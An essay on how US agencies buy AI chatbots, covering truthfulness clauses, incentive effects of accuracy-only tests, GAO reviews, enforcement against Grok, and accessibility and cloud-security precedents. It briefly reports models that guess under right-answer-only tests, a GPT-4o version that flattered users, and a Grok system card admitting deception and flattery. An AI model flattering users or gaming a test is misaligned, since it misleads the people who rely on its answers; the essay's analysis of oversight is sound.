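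Suppose the benefits agency's contract limits the chatbot's error rate but doesn't cover how the chatbot discloses uncertainty. A cheaper model would pass the same test and save the vendor $100,000 a year, so the vendor switches to it, even though its vague warnings would cost residents $160,000. Or suppose the vendor could spend $80,000 to add follow-up questions that would save residents $120,000. It could expect to receive only $60,000 for them in the later negotiation, so it doesn't add them because it would lose $20,000.

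Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why a bigger reward for the measured quality can make matters worse. In their model a worker divides effort between several tasks. When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best reward for that task is proportional to

*V*₁ − *d* × *V*₂

where *V*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *V*₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* the number of hours that each extra hour on the first takes from the second. (The full formula also lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, as would happen with a small test.)

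Suppose an hour of engineering on test accuracy is worth $300 to the agency and an hour on better warnings is worth $500. If each hour on accuracy takes 0.4 hours from warnings, the agency loses $200 worth of work on warnings, so it should reward accuracy as if an hour were worth $100. If it takes 0.6 hours, the loss is $300, which cancels the gain, so the agency should pay a flat fee with no accuracy bonus.

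AI developers have already had problems with what their tests measure. Kalai and colleagues argued that tests that count only right answers encourage models to guess, and OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after running tests that didn't track flattery.

However, the effect depends on *d*, and some work improves both qualities. A better search of the policy manual finds the right rule more often and also shows more reliably when the manual has no rule. If an hour on the search saved 0.2 hours of work on warnings, *d* would be −0.2 and the formula would give $400. The agency should then reward accuracy more strongly than it would if accuracy were all it cared about. It can encourage such work by asking in the contract for a link to the relevant passage, which the vendor can't supply without a good search.

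The agency can also measure more qualities, such as coverage, needless warnings and consistency. That reduces the problem but requires more grading. The test will always miss some qualities, such as whether a worried resident understands the answer. Buyers can't use a ready-made test either. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal technical standards, told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist yet because AI services vary so much.

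### Whether buyers have the skill to check

GAO's review of 13 federal AI purchases covered 44 contracts and agreements that agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors and found the department's standard contract language on AI out of date.

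A team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't require testing of its planning tool after the contract was awarded. The team lacked time more than skill, because writing a new contract would have made it miss its deadlines.

The other team bought a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. The team noticed that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't write any of this down, and FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. A colleague using the same contract in another state would have had to rediscover the weakness. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

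GAO chose its cases for variety, so they don't show how common such problems are. Only four of the 13 purchases involved generative AI, and agencies signed all the contracts before OMB's current rules on buying AI.

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that old purchasing rules and habits largely determined which AI tools anyone reviewed. Cities often got AI outside formal bidding, for instance through purchases too small to require it or as new features in software they already had. In those cases staff had no solicitation in which to ask for test results. A city with a good accuracy clause could still fail to apply it to a chatbot that its payroll supplier added in a software update.

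Procurement staff seem to want stronger checks. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals, who all agreed that someone independent should evaluate AI systems and that vendors should disclose risks before the sale. Hickok's organisation has campaigned for such rules for years, but the result is consistent with GAO's finding that officials asked for vetted contract terms they could reuse.

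Not every agency needs its own experts if a few skilled buyers share their work, and the federal government has some such buyers. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several language models. Its staff ran the same tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Managers of the Maven targeting programme gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts.

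Agencies fail to share what they learn from AI purchases. GAO found that the four buying agencies did not require staff to record these lessons, and all four accepted its recommendation to change this. If they follow through, the benefits agency could reuse another agency's grading rules and pass marks, but somebody would still have to write the questions about Missouri's benefit cards.

### Whether anyone has enforced a truthfulness clause

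Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the "repercussions" for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". As of early December 2026, no agency is publicly known to have ended a contract, withheld payment or suspended a model for that reason.

Hickok cites xAI's Grok as a case where the government should have acted. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told OMB that Grok broke the executive order. The coalition's examples included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its doubts about how many people died in the Holocaust. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. GSA still offered Grok in late November.

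This is weaker evidence of lax enforcement than it appears. Grok gave those well-known answers in May 2025, two months before the order, and xAI blamed the claims about South Africa on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. OMB could reasonably have asked for more recent answers. But an agency could have collected them in an afternoon by asking the version it had bought a few hundred historical questions, and no agency is known to have published such a test.

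There are innocent explanations for the silence. GSA's final clause is less than two months old. OMB asked agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable, so many of the cheap deals from 2025 may never have included the principles. Vendors may also have fixed problems after a phone call, which would be the best outcome but leave no public record.

Other explanations are less reassuring. Hickok points out that users' complaints about false answers usually go to the vendor. The agency may therefore never learn it has grounds to act. An official who ends a $0.42 contract also saves almost no money and has to explain to colleagues why they no longer have the chatbot.

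Agencies do drop AI tools that disappoint them, and they seldom need to prove a breach of contract to do so. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a pre-production system that scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials had decided it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The Army rejected a proposal to license AI for its combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year.

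Declining to renew is therefore a more realistic threat than termination, and GSA will soon be able to use it because the Google, xAI and Perplexity deals expire in February and March 2027. Before agreeing on a new price, GSA could ask each company for its results on questions where reliable sources conflict, and publish those results.

### Whether vendors improve the model or the paperwork

No developer has publicly said that a procurement clause led it to change how its model handles uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated, but this is weak evidence that such clauses influence vendors, because the study period began well before the executive order and commercial customers also want well-calibrated models.

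A researcher would need a comparison group to isolate the effect of the clauses. Suppose that since the order, models from developers that sell to the federal government had improved by 12 percentage points at acknowledging conflicting evidence, and models from other developers had improved by 10. The clauses could then account for perhaps two points of the improvement. Even that estimate would be doubtful, because nearly all the largest developers sell to the government, and they differ from the rest in many other ways.

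The order's other demand, for neutrality, may have encouraged vendors to publish tests of political bias, though the timing is only weak evidence of this. OpenAI published a test in October 2025 and Anthropic published one in November, both within four months of the order. But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Neither test measured whether a model's answers acknowledge when something is unknown.

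Vendors' documentation has been uneven. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about them, and the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias". Because OMB sets no minimum level of detail, a vendor can meet an agency's request for a card by submitting a few pages approved by its lawyers, which is much cheaper than retraining a model.

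A clause can help the buyer even if no vendor changes its product. If one bidder's chatbot gets 12% of questions wrong and another's gets 5%, the benefits agency avoids 700 wrong answers a month by testing both and buying the better one. The agency only has to be able to tell them apart. If many agencies bought this way, the losing bidder would have a reason to improve, and no agency would have to prove a breach.

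### What accessibility and cloud security rules achieved

Public buyers have changed software before. In the mid-1990s Massachusetts threatened to stop buying Windows 95 because it worked badly with screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind employees. Microsoft put more staff on accessibility, and in 1997 it released a component that helped screen readers read what was on the screen. The state was a large customer with a credible threat, and a blind employee could check in a minute whether a screen reader worked with the software.

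Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors and GSA developed a standard form on which a company describes how well its product meets each requirement. In 2015, Laura DeLancey compared such forms with automated tests of library databases and found that some vendors had claimed support for standards that their products failed.

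In 2023 GSA found that fewer than 30% of federal agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and other items fully met the Section 508 accessibility standards, more than 20 years after the rules took effect. Agencies produce much of that material themselves, so the figure doesn't measure vendors' software alone. But it does show that a purchasing rule may achieve little when vendors report on their own compliance and agencies rarely reject a product.

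Cloud security rules had stronger enforcement. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has required cloud services to pass a security assessment, normally by an accredited outside firm, before agencies use them. Once one agency has authorised a service, others can reuse the assessment. In 2019 GAO found that the number of authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years, but 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed were also using services that had not been authorised. Nobody has shown how many breaches the programme prevented.

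The best measurement of this kind comes from construction. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities then adopted the standard more often, and more local professionals trained in it. As with cloud security, an independent body certified the result, so a city didn't have to take the builder's word or employ its own experts.

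Federal rules on language models are closer to the accessibility rules than to FedRAMP, because the vendor describes its own product and nobody has to test it before the sale. GSA could move them closer to FedRAMP by having an independent laboratory test each model once on questions with missing or conflicting evidence, and letting every agency use the results. The laboratory could report how often a model's answers disclosed that the sources disagreed, though it couldn't certify the model as truthful in general.

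Developers might respond with a separate government product, as cloud companies did. Giving federal users a version with instructions to report conflicting evidence would take little work, and the public version could stay as it is. State agencies can now buy through the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, so the benefits agency might get the government version, while a resident asking about food stamps at home would still be using the public one.
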